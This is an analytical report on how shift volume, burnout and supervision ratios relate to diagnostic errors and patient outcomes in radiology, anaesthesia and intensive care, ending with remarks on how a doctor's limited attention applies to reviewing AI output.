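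Their 2023 study largely avoided the problem by comparing examinations instead of shifts. For each examination with an error, the researchers randomly chose two without one, matched by radiologist and type of examination (Medical Xpress, 2023). Examinations with errors came from shifts averaging 50 scans and the others from shifts averaging 45.4, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Study Assesses Contributing Factors to Diagnostic Errors in Neuroradiology*. The gap shrank from about 12 scans to fewer than five. AuntMinnie's *Neuroradiology exam reading errors slow workflow, boost shift volume* gives odds ratios of 1.27 for higher volume and 1.69 for weekend work.

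Radiologists had also spent longer on the scans they misread, 16.3 minutes compared with 14.8, probably because hard scans take longer and are easier to get wrong. The times were measured from the completion of the previous report, so they included phone calls. The result doesn't fit the simple explanation that busy radiologists make errors because they rush the scans they misread.

*Shift Volume Directly Impacts Neuroradiology Error Rate* (Ivanovic, Broadhead and colleagues, 2024) reports that error rates rose with the number of scans per shift. The study counted 643 errors, nearly 92% of them clinically significant. There were 1.34 errors per 1,000 scans on shifts of 19 scans or fewer, 1.88 on shifts of 20 to 28, and 2.6 on shifts of 29 or more. On shifts of 67 to 90 scans, the rate reached 3.03.

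The paper calls this last rate 226% higher than the lowest, but it is 126% higher, or 2.26 times as high. The paper also says that limiting shifts to 19 scans could cut errors by 57%, but a fall from the overall rate of 2.36 to 1.34 would be a 43% cut.

The corrected figures are still large, and they are the best published evidence for a link between volume and errors. The figures probably overstate how sharp the thresholds are, because Ivanovic and colleagues chose the cut-offs that best separated the groups in their own data. They also did not adjust for shift length, which ranged from six to 12 hours, or for the difficulty of the scans. They suspect that the busiest shifts contained more simple scans, in which case their rates would understate the effect of volume.

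A smaller Dutch study by Ömer Kasalak and colleagues identified 49 CT reports that were later amended because of an error. On the days of those errors, the radiologist's workload averaged 121% of his or her own norm, according to AuntMinnie. Comparing radiologists with themselves removes differences in skill, but busy days still offer more chances for error. If a radiologist's daily workload had a standard deviation of 46% of its average, those extra chances would produce the 121% even if the error rate did not rise with workload.

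### The claim about 20 CT scans a day

Articles on radiology errors sometimes say that errors rise sharply when a radiologist reads more than 20 body CT scans a day. Iannessi and colleagues call the increase significant. Of the 35 radiologists they surveyed in the south of France, 80% read more than 20 CT scans in a four-hour shift, which would put most of them far above that daily number.

They cite a 2005 article by a British radiologist, who had written in 2000 that error rates "more than doubled" above 20 scans a day. His source was *Interpretation of abdominal CT* (Bechtold, Chen and colleagues, 1997), in which three to five radiologists reviewed the scans of 694 patients on the morning after each scan. They found 56 errors, of which 19 were clinically significant and seven affected treatment. The researchers found no significant relationship between errors and the number of cases read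 per day.

The error rate may well have been higher on the busy days, but with 56 errors in total, a doubling could easily be due to chance. The study did find a significant difference between individual radiologists, whose error rates ranged from 3.6% to 16.1%. It concluded that the reader's skill matters most, so it is an odd source for a universal limit of 20.

### Why the same count can mean different workloads

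Ivanovic and colleagues report that Britain's Royal College of Radiologists recommended in 2012 that a radiologist read up to six CT or MRI scans an hour, including up to two complex ones. The Japanese College of Radiology recommended up to four an hour in 2022, and the American College of Radiology has no such guideline.

Suppose a simple scan takes 10 minutes to read and a complex one takes 30, roughly in line with the British figures. Two radiologists each have 24 scans to read in an eight-hour shift, and each spends nine minutes of every hour on the phone, as in the on-call study.

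| | First radiologist | Second radiologist |
|---|---|---|
| Simple scans | 24 | 12 |
| Complex scans | 0 | 12 |
| Reading time | 4 h | 8 h |
| Phone calls | 1 h 12 min | 1 h 12 min |
| Total | 5 h 12 min | 9 h 12 min |

The first radiologist finishes early. The second has to spend 15% less time on every scan to finish on time. A slower colleague with the second list would have to cut more time from each scan, yet all three would count as equally busy under a limit of 24 scans a day.

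The risk of error also differs between types of scan. In Nottingham, Dean and colleagues found discrepancies of any size in 21.6% of body scans and 5.4% of scans of blood vessels. The discrepancy rate in the busiest hour of the night, from 11 p.m. to midnight, was 14.8%, almost the same as the average of 14.5%. They did not measure each trainee's workload, so the similar rates are only weak evidence against an effect of volume.

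Counting billing units instead of scans would help only a little, because the units don't reflect how difficult each case is, and phone calls don't count towards them. *Radiologic Windchill*, a review of productivity measures, calls for broader measures that include the rest of a radiologist's work. A fixed limit would also need revising if AI left radiologists with harder cases, a possibility that *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* raises.

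### Whether to cap daily reading

Ivanovic and colleagues want neuroradiologists to read no more than 19 to 26 scans per shift. They argue that a cap would prevent errors and make the job more attractive, and they note that the median malpractice award in neuroradiology was almost $2.9 million in 2019. A cap would also give doctors grounds to refuse extra work, which is hard to do when patients are waiting.

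The fullest argument against caps is a 2022 review in the journal *Radiology* by radiologists and vision scientists. They accept that accuracy will almost certainly fall at some point as workload, speed and hours increase, but they object to caps because nobody knows where that point lies for any individual radiologist.

They give several reasons. The 2015 speed experiment had only five readers, and one of them missed less when reading faster. The teleradiology study linked volume to errors across a whole practice, so it doesn't show when a particular radiologist becomes unsafe. Individuals also vary a great deal, as the Mayo Clinic fellows did at night.

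Forcing radiologists to slow down could also increase errors. The review cites a study in which observations trainees made late in viewing an image were more likely to be false alarms than real findings, so extra time might lead a radiologist to second-guess a correct reading.

The review particularly criticizes limits based on seconds per image, which lawyers have begun to use. According to keystroke records in one 2020 malpractice case, a radiologist spent 6 minutes and 27 seconds on a CT scan of the head and neck, or about half a second per image. The review calculates that a typical American radiologist in private practice, reading 34 abdominal CT scans a day with 679 images each, has about 0.86 seconds per image after calls and breaks. The number of images is also partly arbitrary, because a computer can turn the same scan into thick slices or five times as many thin ones. This is a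 good argument against calling one radiologist negligent for working at the normal pace, but it doesn't show that the normal pace is safe.

The reviewers fear that an arbitrary limit on reading would leave a backlog of unread scans without reducing errors. They compare it to the 80-hour limit on American trainees' working week. Bertrand Bell, who led the commission behind New York's original rule, later said he had worked it out informally on his porch. Trainees slept better under the limits, but a meta-analysis found no uniform benefit to patients. Slower reading and shorter shifts also conflict, because a radiologist who takes longer over the same list finishes later.

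The review favors measuring how each radiologist's accuracy changes with speed and setting workloads accordingly. This would be better than a single limit for everyone, but serious errors are so rare that a department would need years of data on each person. In the meantime, staffing and payment would still determine radiologists' daily quotas, which have no better scientific basis than a cap. The review argues convincingly against precise legal limits, but less so against a provisional ceiling on extreme days.

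The extra staffing needed for a low cap is easier to estimate. At the rates Ivanovic and colleagues found, a shift of 80 scans produces about 0.24 detected errors. Spreading those scans over shifts of 19 would reduce that to about 0.11 but take about three more shifts. If lower volume caused the whole difference, a department would need about 24 extra shifts to prevent one detected error. The number of extra shifts per error prevented would be lower if undetected errors were counted, because the department detected only some of its errors, but few hospitals have enough spare radiologists to staff the extra shifts.

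Kasalak and colleagues reject absolute workload limits and propose limits relative to each radiologist's usual workload, according to Radiology Business' *Diagnostic errors occur mostly when radiologists exceed their average daily production*. A relative limit accounts for differences in reading speed and specialty. But a radiologist who is overloaded every day has a high average, and so gets a high limit.

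Ivanovic's department began by reducing its most extreme shifts without adding new ones. At the error rates it recorded, replacing one shift of 80 scans and one of 20 with two of 50 would reduce detected errors by about 13%.

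## How burnout removes senior doctors' time from the system

Shorter shifts and smaller reading lists require more senior doctors, but burnout leaves hospitals with fewer. Burned-out doctors are more likely to cut their hours or resign. If the hospital doesn't replace them, their colleagues take on the work and may burn out in turn. Researchers have good evidence that doctors work fewer hours after burning out, but weaker evidence that the work then shifts to colleagues and burns them out too.

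### How many doctors are burned out

*Physician burnout rate continues to decline, falling to nearly 42%* (Berg, 2026) reports that 41.9% of doctors in the newest large American survey had at least one symptom of burnout in 2025. The rate was 43.2% in 2024 and 48.2% in 2023. The American Medical Association (AMA) received nearly 19,000 responses for the 2025 survey from doctors in 106 health organisations, but Berg gives no response rate. About a third of the organisations held an AMA award for their work on staff wellbeing, so the national rate may be higher. Radiology had the fifth-highest rate of any specialty, 45.2%, according to Berg's *These 9 physician specialties report highest burnout rates*.

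A national survey of 7,643 doctors is a better guide to the long-term trend, because its methods have been similar since 2011. *Changes in Burnout and Satisfaction With Work-Life Integration in Physicians* (Shanafelt, West and colleagues, 2025) found at least one symptom of burnout in 45.5% of doctors in 2011, 38.2% in 2020, 62.8% in 2021 and 45.2% in 2023, close to the 2011 rate. The doctors' odds of burnout in 2023 were 1.82 times those of other American workers.

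Only 292 of those doctors were radiologists. Becker's Hospital Review's *5 mental health trends in radiology* puts their burnout rate at 41.8%, below the average for all doctors. But Henderson, reporting on a talk by Shanafelt, writes that radiologists' burnout in 2023 was above average. With so few radiologists, the sampling error is almost six percentage points either way, which is too large to tell from the survey whether their rate is above or below average.

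*Artificial Intelligence and Radiologist Burnout*, a Chinese study, had the highest response rate of the surveys, with answers from 6,726 of the 7,520 radiologists invited (89.4%). About 40% of respondents were burned out, with a small difference between those who used AI and those who didn't. A high response rate matters because burned-out doctors may be too busy to answer a survey or especially keen to answer it, and either could skew the results.

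### How the definition changes the figure

A review of studies covering 109,628 people found at least 142 definitions of burnout or its components, and burnout rates from 0 to 80.5%, according to Radiology Business' *How prevalent is burnout?*. *Best Practices* (2024) pooled 43 studies of radiologists. Burnout averaged 34% in the studies that asked a single question about it, and the studies that used the Maslach inventory found high emotional exhaustion in 54% of radiologists.

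Some of that gap could be real, because different studies survey different doctors. But the figures also vary within a single group, depending on the measure used. *Physician Well-Being, Burnout Symptoms, and Workplace Characteristics Among CARRA-Member Pediatric Rheumatologists* surveyed 164 specialists in childhood joint disease. Of these, 64% said they had felt burned out from work in the past month. On a question that let them choose between grades of burnout, 48.3% reported at least one symptom. On a seven-point wellbeing index, 36% scored as high risk.

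Among Slovak radiology staff, *Burnout and Associated Risk Factors* found that 24.8% were at risk of burnout by their overall score, but 61.9% had a high-risk score on at least one dimension of burnout. Because the rate depends on which score is used, a hospital can't use a published rate to estimate how much of its doctors' time it is likely to lose. It can learn more by asking its own doctors the same question every year.

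### Whether seniority protects against burnout

In the AMA data, burnout peaks in mid-career. Berg's *Mid-career physicians report higher burnout rates* gives 40.8% for doctors in their first five years after training, 48.8% in years six to ten, and 35.8% for those with more than 20 years. The rate may be lower among the most experienced doctors partly because burned-out colleagues of the same age have already left. The most experienced doctors are also the most likely to go soon, as 34.9% expected to leave their practice within two years, many of them probably to retire.

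Comparisons between junior and senior doctors point in both directions.

| Survey | Less senior | More senior |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2025 | Trainees: 28.6% | Practising doctors: 41.9% |
| United Kingdom, 2025 | Trainees: 61% | Trainers: 47% |
| South Korean intensive care, 2019 | Fellows: 98% | Full professors: 80% |
| Cardiac intensive care | 1 to 7 years in practice: 25% | 8 or more years: 43% |

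The American trainee figure comes from Garvey (2026), *Latest data shows 28.6% burnout rate among resident physicians*, and is based on about 3,000 responses from 29 organisations. It may be too low for the country as a whole, because another American study, cited in Sucharitrak (2026), *Artificial Intelligence and Clinician Burnout in the United States*, found burnout in about 45% of trainees.

British trainees are at greater risk of burnout than the senior doctors who train them, according to Healthcare Conferences UK. Those figures count everyone at "moderate to high risk", so they are not comparable with the American ones. Britain's medical regulator, the General Medical Council (GMC), surveyed more than 51,000 trainees and nearly 23,000 trainers in 2026, and again found 61% of trainees at that level of risk (Wilkinson and Dean (2026), in *Staff shortages continue to impact doctor training,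 survey shows*). But the GMC (2026) also reported that burnout risk had risen in parts of the trainer workforce. This would be expected if work were moving up to trainers, though the survey does not establish the reason.

The steepest fall in burnout with seniority is in South Korea. For *Burnout among intensivists and critical care fellows in South Korea*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) surveyed 502 intensive care doctors five years before the trainees' mass resignation, and 253 (50.4%) responded. They counted a doctor as burned out if any one of the three Maslach dimensions was abnormal. By that definition, 88.1% of respondents were burned out, including 58 of the 59 fellows. Because nearly everyone met the definition, it hardly distinguishes one doctor from another. Severe burnout affected 59.3% of respondents overall, 66% of fellows and 47% of full professors.

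A Brazilian survey, *Burnout and life satisfaction among physicians working in intensive care units*, also found burnout about 25% less common in doctors over 50. The exception is *Physician Burnout and Work Satisfaction in the Cardiac Intensive Care Unit*, which found that doctors with at least eight years in practice did worse. Seniority probably protects doctors when it brings fewer night shifts and more control over the job, so a senior doctor who takes over a trainee's night shifts loses that advantage.

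### Whether more work causes burnout

Most surveys ask about workload and burnout at the same time, so they cannot show which came first. In AuntMinnie's *Almost half of private practice rads experience burnout*, radiologists on call in the evening, overnight or at weekends had 2.53 times the odds of burnout. On-call work may have caused the burnout, or the practices with the worst rotas may have had other problems that contributed to it.

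Jung, Bodendieck and colleagues (2026), in *Changes in working hours and burnout levels among physicians*, followed 333 doctors in the German state of Saxony from 2020 to 2024. More than half reported a shorter working week, by an average of 10 hours. Each hour cut from the week was associated with a burnout score about 1% lower in 2024, or about 10% lower for a 10-hour cut, after adjusting for burnout in 2020.

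That is a modest gain for cutting a 49-hour week by a fifth. Shorter hours also were not significantly associated with the part of the score that measures exhaustion from dealing with patients. Across the whole group, the average week fell from 49 hours to 45.5, and average burnout did not change.

Even in this study, it is unclear whether hours or burnout changed first, because Jung and colleagues measured both at the same two points. A doctor who moved from a hospital to a quiet practice may have gained shorter hours and a better manager at the same time, and either could have reduced burnout. The study supports a link between hours and burnout, but it does not suggest that hours are the main cause.

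### From burnout to lost hours

Payroll records provide stronger evidence of a link between burnout and reduced hours. Shanafelt, Mungo and colleagues (2016), in *Longitudinal Study Evaluating the Association between Physician Burnout and Changes in Professional Work Effort*, surveyed Mayo Clinic doctors in 2011 and 2013, with response rates of 69.7% and 76.9%, and then checked payroll records for the hours they were paid to work. Each extra point on a seven-point exhaustion scale was associated with 43% higher odds of cutting hours in the next two years.

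The doctors were exhausted before they cut their hours, and the data on those cuts did not come from the doctors themselves. The researchers also found that when a doctor's exhaustion rose by a point between the two surveys, the odds of that doctor reducing their hours in the following year were 28% higher. A consistently gloomy temperament cannot explain this result, but a new problem at home could cause both the exhaustion and the move to part-time work.

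The National Academy of Medicine's *Potential Impact of Burnout on the US Physician Workforce* estimates that burnout reduced American doctors' total working time by about 1% between 2011 and 2014, as much as the graduating classes of seven medical schools would supply. In a department of ten senior doctors who each work 50 hours a week, 1% is five hours a week in total. A department could easily absorb that, but the loss may be uneven, and some departments may lose a whole post.

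Burned-out doctors are also more likely to leave their jobs altogether. *Estimating institutional physician turnover attributable to self-reported burnout and associated financial burden* (Hamidi, Bohman and colleagues, 2018) matched 472 Stanford doctors' survey answers from 2013 with the staff list two years later. Of those who had been burned out, 21% had left, compared with 10% of the others. The difference remained after adjusting for working hours, surgical specialty, sleep problems, anxiety and depression.

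The adjustment left out age, sex and rank because the researchers had anonymised the data. The survey's overall response rate was only 34.9%. Doctors who left Stanford may also have taken jobs at other hospitals. Even if burnout caused the whole difference, it would explain about 14 of the 61 departures. Most doctors leave for other reasons, such as retirement or a better offer.

The problem looks much larger in surveys that ask doctors whether they intend to leave. *Well-Being Parameters and Intention to Leave Current Institution Among Academic Physicians* found that about a third of 18,719 American doctors had at least a moderate intention to leave their institution within two years. Medical Protection (2026), which defends doctors in legal cases, reports that more than one in five doctors in Britain say they are likely to leave the profession.

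In a Stanford survey, 133 doctors said they intended to leave within two years, but only 33 of them did. Another 26 left without having reported that intention, so the survey missed nearly half of the doctors who left.

### What happens when one of ten leaves

Suppose ten senior doctors each work 50 hours a week, and none of the work can wait or go to trainees. If one leaves, the other nine must each work 55.6 hours, 11% more. If a second leaves, the remaining eight must each work 62.5 hours, 25% more than at the start. The second departure adds more to each remaining doctor's week than the first did because fewer doctors are left to share the work.

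Ivanovic and colleagues matched misread neuroradiology examinations with correctly read ones and found that the misread ones came from shifts with about 11% more scans. For a neuroradiologist who reads 45 scans a shift, that is about five more.

Reduced hours have the same effect but are harder to see. If five of the ten cut back to 40 hours, the department loses as much time as if one had resigned, but the staff list still has ten names. If the five full-time doctors absorb those hours, each works 60 hours. They are then the most likely to ask for shorter hours.

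How far the loop continues depends on how strongly doctors react to the extra work. If the German association held in reverse, 5.6 more hours a week would raise a doctor's burnout score by about 6%. At Stanford's rates, a group of nine doctors would normally lose about 1.2 members over two years, or about 1.9 if all nine burned out.

On these figures, one resignation is unlikely to set off a collapse, but unfilled posts do more damage. At Stanford's overall turnover of 13% every two years, a department of ten that could not hire would have between seven and eight doctors after four years, each doing about a third more work. The losses may be larger, because neither study tested what doctors do when their workload jumps suddenly and no replacement is coming.

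### Whether burned-out doctors make more errors

A burned-out senior doctor who stays may also do worse work. Sucharitrak describes a survey of more than 6,500 American physicians in which burnout was associated with more than double the risk of a recent major medical error, regardless of the safety grade of the doctor's unit. Parikh and Lexa cite a 2022 BMJ meta-analysis that linked burnout to twice as many patient safety incidents and a more than threefold increase in doctors' intention to leave.

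If burnout really doubles errors, its effect is larger than the 50% rise that the Mayo Clinic fellows showed at night. But doctors in the American survey reported their own errors, and the association could have several explanations. Harming a patient may leave a doctor exhausted and cynical. Understaffing may cause both burnout and mistakes. Burned-out doctors may also judge themselves more harshly and report errors that happier colleagues would not.

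The Stanford data show how much self-reports can exaggerate the link between burnout and doctors leaving. Burned-out doctors were 41 percentage points more likely than others to say they would leave but only 11 points more likely to do so, a difference about a quarter as large. Nobody knows whether reports of medical errors are inflated to the same extent.

The radiology studies of night work and reading volume have the opposite weakness, since other people found the errors but the researchers did not measure burnout. A radiology department could combine the two methods by having a third party match doctors' survey answers to their reread reports, as Stanford did with survey answers and its staff list. It would need to compare doctors with similar shifts and cases to separate the effect of burnout from that of workload. Until someone does this, there is better evidence that burnout reduces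 the time senior doctors work than that it makes them less accurate.

### What reduces burnout

*Human-centered digital ecosystem* (Ren, Qu and Sun, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of 52 studies in which changes to the job, such as better workflow and limits on duty hours, reduced overall burnout significantly more than resilience training alone. The paper doesn't say how large the difference was, which a hospital would need to know before choosing the more expensive option.

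The finding is plausible because a resilience course doesn't change the main sources of stress in the AMA survey. Berg reports that these were poor electronic records, too few staff, administrative work and concerns about leadership. Such courses may appeal to managers more because they are cheap and take staff off the rota only briefly than because of their results.

But limits on trainees' hours can add to seniors' work, so a study that surveyed only the trainees could overstate the benefit.

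Radiology Business reports a survey in which doctors who took more than three weeks' holiday a year, or had a colleague fully cover their electronic inbox while they were away, had lower rates of burnout. Doctors who worried about finding cover were less likely to take that much leave. The survey can't show that holidays prevent burnout, because doctors in well-staffed departments find it easier to get away and may burn out less anyway. It does suggest that a generous leave policy helps little unless someone covers the absent doctor's work.

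Removing work avoids that difficulty. For nine doctors to do the work of ten without longer hours, the department has to eliminate 50 of its 500 weekly hours. This may be possible outside radiology. Sucharitrak cites an observational study in which doctors spent two hours on electronic records and paperwork for every hour with patients. If that ratio held for the whole week, cutting that work by 15% would save the 50 hours, and hospitals now hope to do this with AI note-taking software. Radiologists have less to gain, because they spend most of their time reading scans.

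The remaining option is to hire before anyone leaves. If the department in the example hired an eleventh senior doctor, its seniors would work 45 hours a week, and the next resignation would bring that back to 50. Stanford spent between $268,000 and $957,000 to recruit and set up each new faculty doctor. Hamidi and colleagues estimate that halving burnout would save Stanford between $7.8 million and $27.8 million over two years. Their estimate assumes that burnout caused all the extra departures, but it leaves out the income lost while posts are empty.

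## How many patients or reports one senior doctor can supervise

A hospital that cannot hire more senior doctors can ask each one to supervise more work done by others. The supervision ratio is the number of patients, operations or reports that one senior doctor oversees in the same period. Supervising an operation takes less time than performing it, so a ratio can seem manageable on average and still be too high when two patients need the same doctor at once.

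### Why demands on a supervisor collide

Suppose each operation needs the senior doctor in the room for 20% of its length, at random moments. With two operations running at the same time, both need the doctor at once 4% of the time. With three, at least two need the doctor at once 10% of the time, and with four, 18%, even though the four together add up to only 80% of the doctor's time.

In practice, the moments when patients need an anaesthesiologist are not random, because operating rooms tend to start together in the morning. Epstein and Dexter (2012), in *Influence of Supervision Ratios by Anesthesiologists on First-case Starts and Critical Portions*, used a year of computer records from 24 operating rooms at a Philadelphia hospital. They marked every minute when an anaesthesiologist had to be with a patient, such as when the patient was going under, waking up or dangerously short of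 oxygen. They then calculated how often, for at least five minutes, more patients would have needed an anaesthesiologist than there were anaesthesiologists available.

With one anaesthesiologist for every two rooms, this would have happened on 35% of days, mostly before 8 a.m. The estimate is cautious because it assumes any free anaesthesiologist could step in for a busy colleague. Only about 15% of the critical minutes came from dangerous changes in patients' condition. The rest were routine steps, so a hospital could prevent many of these overlaps by staggering the first operations or adding an anaesthesiologist at the start of the day. In an earlier French simulation that Epstein and Dexter describe, one spare anaesthesiologist with no assigned rooms greatly reduced the risk.

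A collision does not have to harm anyone. In a reply to the paper, Abouleish and Stead wrote that an operation may wait until the anaesthesiologist is free, and that anaesthesiologists cover for one another. At the start of the day, the wait would average about 22 minutes. Waiting is reasonable for a patient who is still awake, but not for one whose oxygen level is falling.

### The American anaesthesia study

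University of Michigan researchers tested whether patients do worse when anaesthesiologists cover more operating rooms at once. *Association of Anesthesiologist Staffing Ratio With Surgical Patient Morbidity and Mortality* (2022) covers major surgery other than heart surgery at 23 American hospitals between 2010 and 2017. The researchers compared 578,815 adults, matched for health, operation and hospital.

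Anaesthesiologists sign in and out of each operation, and the researchers used those times to count how many operations each one was covering at any moment. For each patient, they took the time-weighted average of that count over the operation. If the doctor covered two operations for the first hour of a two-hour procedure and four for the second, that patient's ratio was three.

The outcome was death within 30 days or a major cardiac, respiratory, gastrointestinal, urinary, bleeding or infectious complication. After adjustment for risk, it occurred in 5.06% of patients whose anaesthesiologist covered between one and two operations, and in 5.75% of those whose anaesthesiologist covered between three and four.

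| Average number of operations covered | Patients | Deaths or complications per 1,000 | Extra per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1, up to 2 | 247,057 | 50.6 | – |
| More than 2, up to 3 | 216,193 | 52.5 | 1.9 |
| More than 3, up to 4 | 67,010 | 57.5 | 6.9 |

The remaining 48,555 patients had an anaesthesiologist who covered no other operation. At the highest ratio, about one extra patient in 145 died or had a major complication. The last increase in the ratio added more harm than the one before it. This would be expected if collisions cause the harm, because they increase faster than the number of rooms.

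Nobody assigned the ratios at random, though, so the estimated effect could be too small or too large. In the University of Michigan's *Surgery risks go up depending upon the anesthesiologist’s workload*, the anaesthesiologist Sachin Kheterpal says that doctors should cover four rooms only when they think it is safe. If hospitals already work that way, the patients at the highest ratio were healthier than the matching could detect, and the true effect is larger than the estimate. But hospitals may also give each anaesthesiologist more rooms on days when they are short of ward nurses. Some complications, such as infections, can develop on the ward long after the anaesthesiologist has left, so the nurse shortage could explain part of the estimated effect.

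An unmeasured factor would have to be fairly strong to explain the whole difference. If it doubled the risk of a complication and affected 20% of patients at the low ratio, it would have to affect about 36% at the high one. The matching would probably have caught a patient characteristic like that, so short staffing at the hospital is a more plausible explanation. The study is good evidence that three to four operations per anaesthesiologist is riskier than one to two, but weaker evidence that the anaesthesiologist's absence is the reason.

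Lower ratios also take more of anaesthesiologists' time. Using the middle of each range, 1,000 operations at a ratio of 3.5 take as much of their time as 286 operations with an anaesthesiologist in the room throughout. At a ratio of 1.5, they take as much as 667. If the ratio caused the whole difference in outcomes, preventing one death or major complication would take about 55 operations' worth of extra anaesthesiologist time. Many hospitals would consider that worth paying for if they could hire enough anaesthesiologists.

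These ratios depend on having a qualified person in every room. The main analysis covered operations in which a nurse anaesthetist stayed with the patient and trainees did little. When Epstein and Dexter wrote, American accreditation rules limited each anaesthesiologist to supervising at most two rooms staffed by trainees, so higher ratios applied only to nurse anaesthetists.

A ratio also doesn't account for how much the supervised people can do on their own. In *Comment on Impact of the Percentage of Overlapping Surgery on Patient Outcomes*, Lynde, Mlaver and colleagues (2023) point out that a study of 87,000 operations, some of which overlapped with another by the same surgeon, did not record how experienced the trainees were or which parts of the operations overlapped. Each operation counts as one case, even though a trainee close to qualifying can do much of a common operation with little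 help and a beginner cannot.

### Intensive care

Intensive care specialists are responsible for patients over days, so they have more chance than anaesthesiologists to catch up on something they put off. Of the four large studies that have looked for a link between the number of patients per specialist and deaths, only the British one found it.

*Association of Intensive Care Unit Patient-to-Intensivist Ratios With Hospital Mortality* (Gershengorn, Harrison and colleagues, 2017) covered 49,686 adults in 94 British intensive care units that had a single specialist during the day. Adjusted mortality was lowest (15%) at 7.5 patients per specialist. It was 19% at the highest ratios and 22% at the lowest.

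The figure of 7.5 refers to patients seen in a day, not beds. Terzi, Thiery and colleagues (2025), in *Formal guidelines from an expert panel*, point out that a doctor with eight full beds who discharges two patients and admits two more has looked after ten. The figure is also the lowest point of a fitted curve rather than an established safe limit. Half the patients had ratios between 6.9 and 10.8, so the steep ends of the curve depend on relatively few people.

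Much of the same team did not find this curve again in Australia and New Zealand, though they had expected to. *Association of patient-to-intensivist ratio with hospital mortality in Australia and New Zealand* (Gershengorn, Pilcher and colleagues, 2022) found no association between the ratio and mortality, either in 27,380 patients selected to resemble the British group or in a broader group of 91,206. *Association of ICU patient-to-clinician ratios with mortality across two US health systems* (Gershengorn, Anesi and colleagues, 2025) also found no association among 45,036 patients with sepsis or respiratory failure.

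These three studies averaged the ratio over a patient's stay. As Kerlin and Caruso note in *Towards evidence-based staffing* (2022), an average cannot show whether the doctor was overstretched on the day a patient most needed attention. Kahn, Yabes and colleagues avoided this problem in *Intensivist physician-to-patient ratios and mortality in the intensive care unit* (2023) by using doctors' notes to count each specialist's patients every day at ten hospitals run by the University of Pittsburgh's health system. They also found that mortality did not rise with caseload.

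| Study | Patients | Units | Typical patients per specialist | Died in hospital | Link with mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gershengorn and colleagues, UK | 49,686 | 94 | 8.5 | 25.7% | Lowest at 7.5 |
| Gershengorn and colleagues, Australia and New Zealand | 91,206 | 73 | 7.8 | 8.5% | None found |
| Gershengorn and colleagues, two US systems | 45,036 | 27 | 9.3 | 21.5% | None found |
| Kahn and colleagues, Pittsburgh | 51,656 | 29 | 11.8 | 11.8% | None found |

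The null result in the Pittsburgh data is quite informative, because the confidence interval allows at most a 0.7% rise in the daily risk of death for each extra patient, or about 4% for five extra patients. It is less reassuring for days with more than 14 patients, where the interval allows a 15% rise.

### Why the intensive care studies disagree

Gershengorn and colleagues suggested after the Australian and New Zealand study that a specialist's caseload matters only when patients are very ill. A distracted doctor will rarely change the outcome when nearly all patients are going to survive. Patients in that study had an average predicted risk of death of 7.6%, compared with 24.1% in Britain.

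The later American study is evidence against this idea. More than a fifth of its patients died, not far below the British figure, yet the ratio made no detectable difference. The idea could still hold, because the study included only people with sepsis or respiratory failure who had come through the emergency department, and the specialists' other patients may have been less ill and left them more time. But the Australian and New Zealand researchers also found no association when they looked only at units with a predicted mortality of at least 10%. Severity is probably at most part of the explanation.

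Alternatively, other staff may do the work that an overstretched specialist cannot. *The intensive care unit balancing act* (Thomasian, Gershengorn and Wunsch, 2026) notes that Australian and New Zealand units had a median of eight beds per specialist but only three patients per doctor of any grade. Terzi and colleagues similarly put the true figure in North American units at three to five patients per doctor.

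This is plausible, but direct tests have not confirmed it. In Pittsburgh, the results were similar whether or not a trainee, nurse practitioner or physician assistant was helping. In Australia and New Zealand, the ratio still had no detectable effect after adjusting for other doctors and staff. Neither study could test what happens without enough nurses, because all 29 Pittsburgh units usually had one nurse for every two patients, and the Australian and New Zealand units were also well staffed. If a hospital loses its trainees, as South Korean hospitals did in 2024, each specialist may have far more work even if the number of patients per specialist stays the same.

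Neither severity nor teamwork explains why British patients did worst at the lowest ratios. Thomasian and colleagues suggest that doctors who see fewer patients get less practice, as studies of surgery and mechanical ventilation have found. But the daily ratio is a poor measure of practice, because a specialist who sees five patients a day for 40 weeks a year treats more people than one who sees ten a day for 15 weeks. Small units may also differ from large ones in equipment, nursing or range of specialists, any of which could raise mortality.

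The strongest evidence that high patient loads are dangerous comes from a study of eight units in Lyon, described by Terzi and colleagues. The risk of death was twice as high when a doctor had more than 14 patients as when a doctor had fewer than eight (confidence interval 1.3 to 3.2). The daytime average was only 3.6 patients per doctor, so most of the ratios above 14 probably occurred at night or on weekends, when much else about a hospital is different. The French experts recommend at most six intensive care beds per doctor by day and 14 at night and on weekends, but they label both limits as expert opinion. Of their 22 recommendations, only the one against working more than 16 hours in a row had strong evidence.

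Mortality may also be too crude a measure. Thomasian and colleagues cite research showing that doctors spend less time on the patients they discuss last on a ward round. Those patients may wait longer to come off a ventilator, or their families may go home without an explanation, but mortality figures would not show either problem if the patients survived.

A cap on patients per doctor could increase burnout if the same specialists had to work more shifts to meet it. Kahn and colleagues cite a study in which intensive care doctors with less time off between shifts were more likely to burn out, while the number of patients per doctor made no difference.

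### What senior review of trainee reports finds

By the time senior radiologists review trainees' overnight reports in the morning, other doctors have often already acted on them. Dean and colleagues examined 993 reports from Nottingham and found that 56 (5.6%) had a discrepancy that could have altered the patient's care. Eighteen of those discrepancies were major, meaning the trainee had missed or misjudged something critical.

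On average, consultants had to review 18 reports to find one important discrepancy and 55 to find a major one. Discrepancy rates ranged from 12.7% to 17.9% across the four training grades, with no significant difference between them. The most junior grade had the lowest rate, possibly because the more experienced trainees took the harder scans. Consultants therefore could not have saved much time by checking only the most junior trainees' reports.

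The trainees produced about 47 reports a night. If each scan took ten minutes to reread properly, one consultant would need almost eight hours to review one night's reports. In Nottingham, 48 consultants shared the reviews, so each checked about 21 reports over the three weeks. The 5.6% figure is therefore weak evidence of what one senior doctor would find when facing a long queue every morning.

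It also depends on treating the consultant's opinion as correct. One reviewer on routine duty checked each report, no panel settled disagreements, and a single trainee classified how serious each discrepancy was. In some of the 56 cases, the consultant may have changed a trainee's correct reading, or a second consultant might have disagreed with the first.

Errors that both doctors missed are a bigger problem, because they do not appear in the data. The consultants were reviewing existing reports, and a confidently worded report can lead the second reader to make the same mistake. If the consultants caught 80% of the important errors, the trainees would have made 70, and 14 would have gone uncorrected.

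Dean and colleagues checked patients' records two years later and found no documented harm, which is reassuring about the errors the consultants corrected. But they followed up only the cases with a discrepancy, so they could not have found harm from errors that both doctors missed.

### What carries over to reviewing AI output

The collision problem applies to AI output that needs an immediate response. Two stroke alerts can arrive in the same minute, and a radiologist can deal with only one at a time. A draft report on a routine scan can wait, so how many drafts one doctor can review depends mainly on how long each review takes and how many errors the hospital will tolerate.

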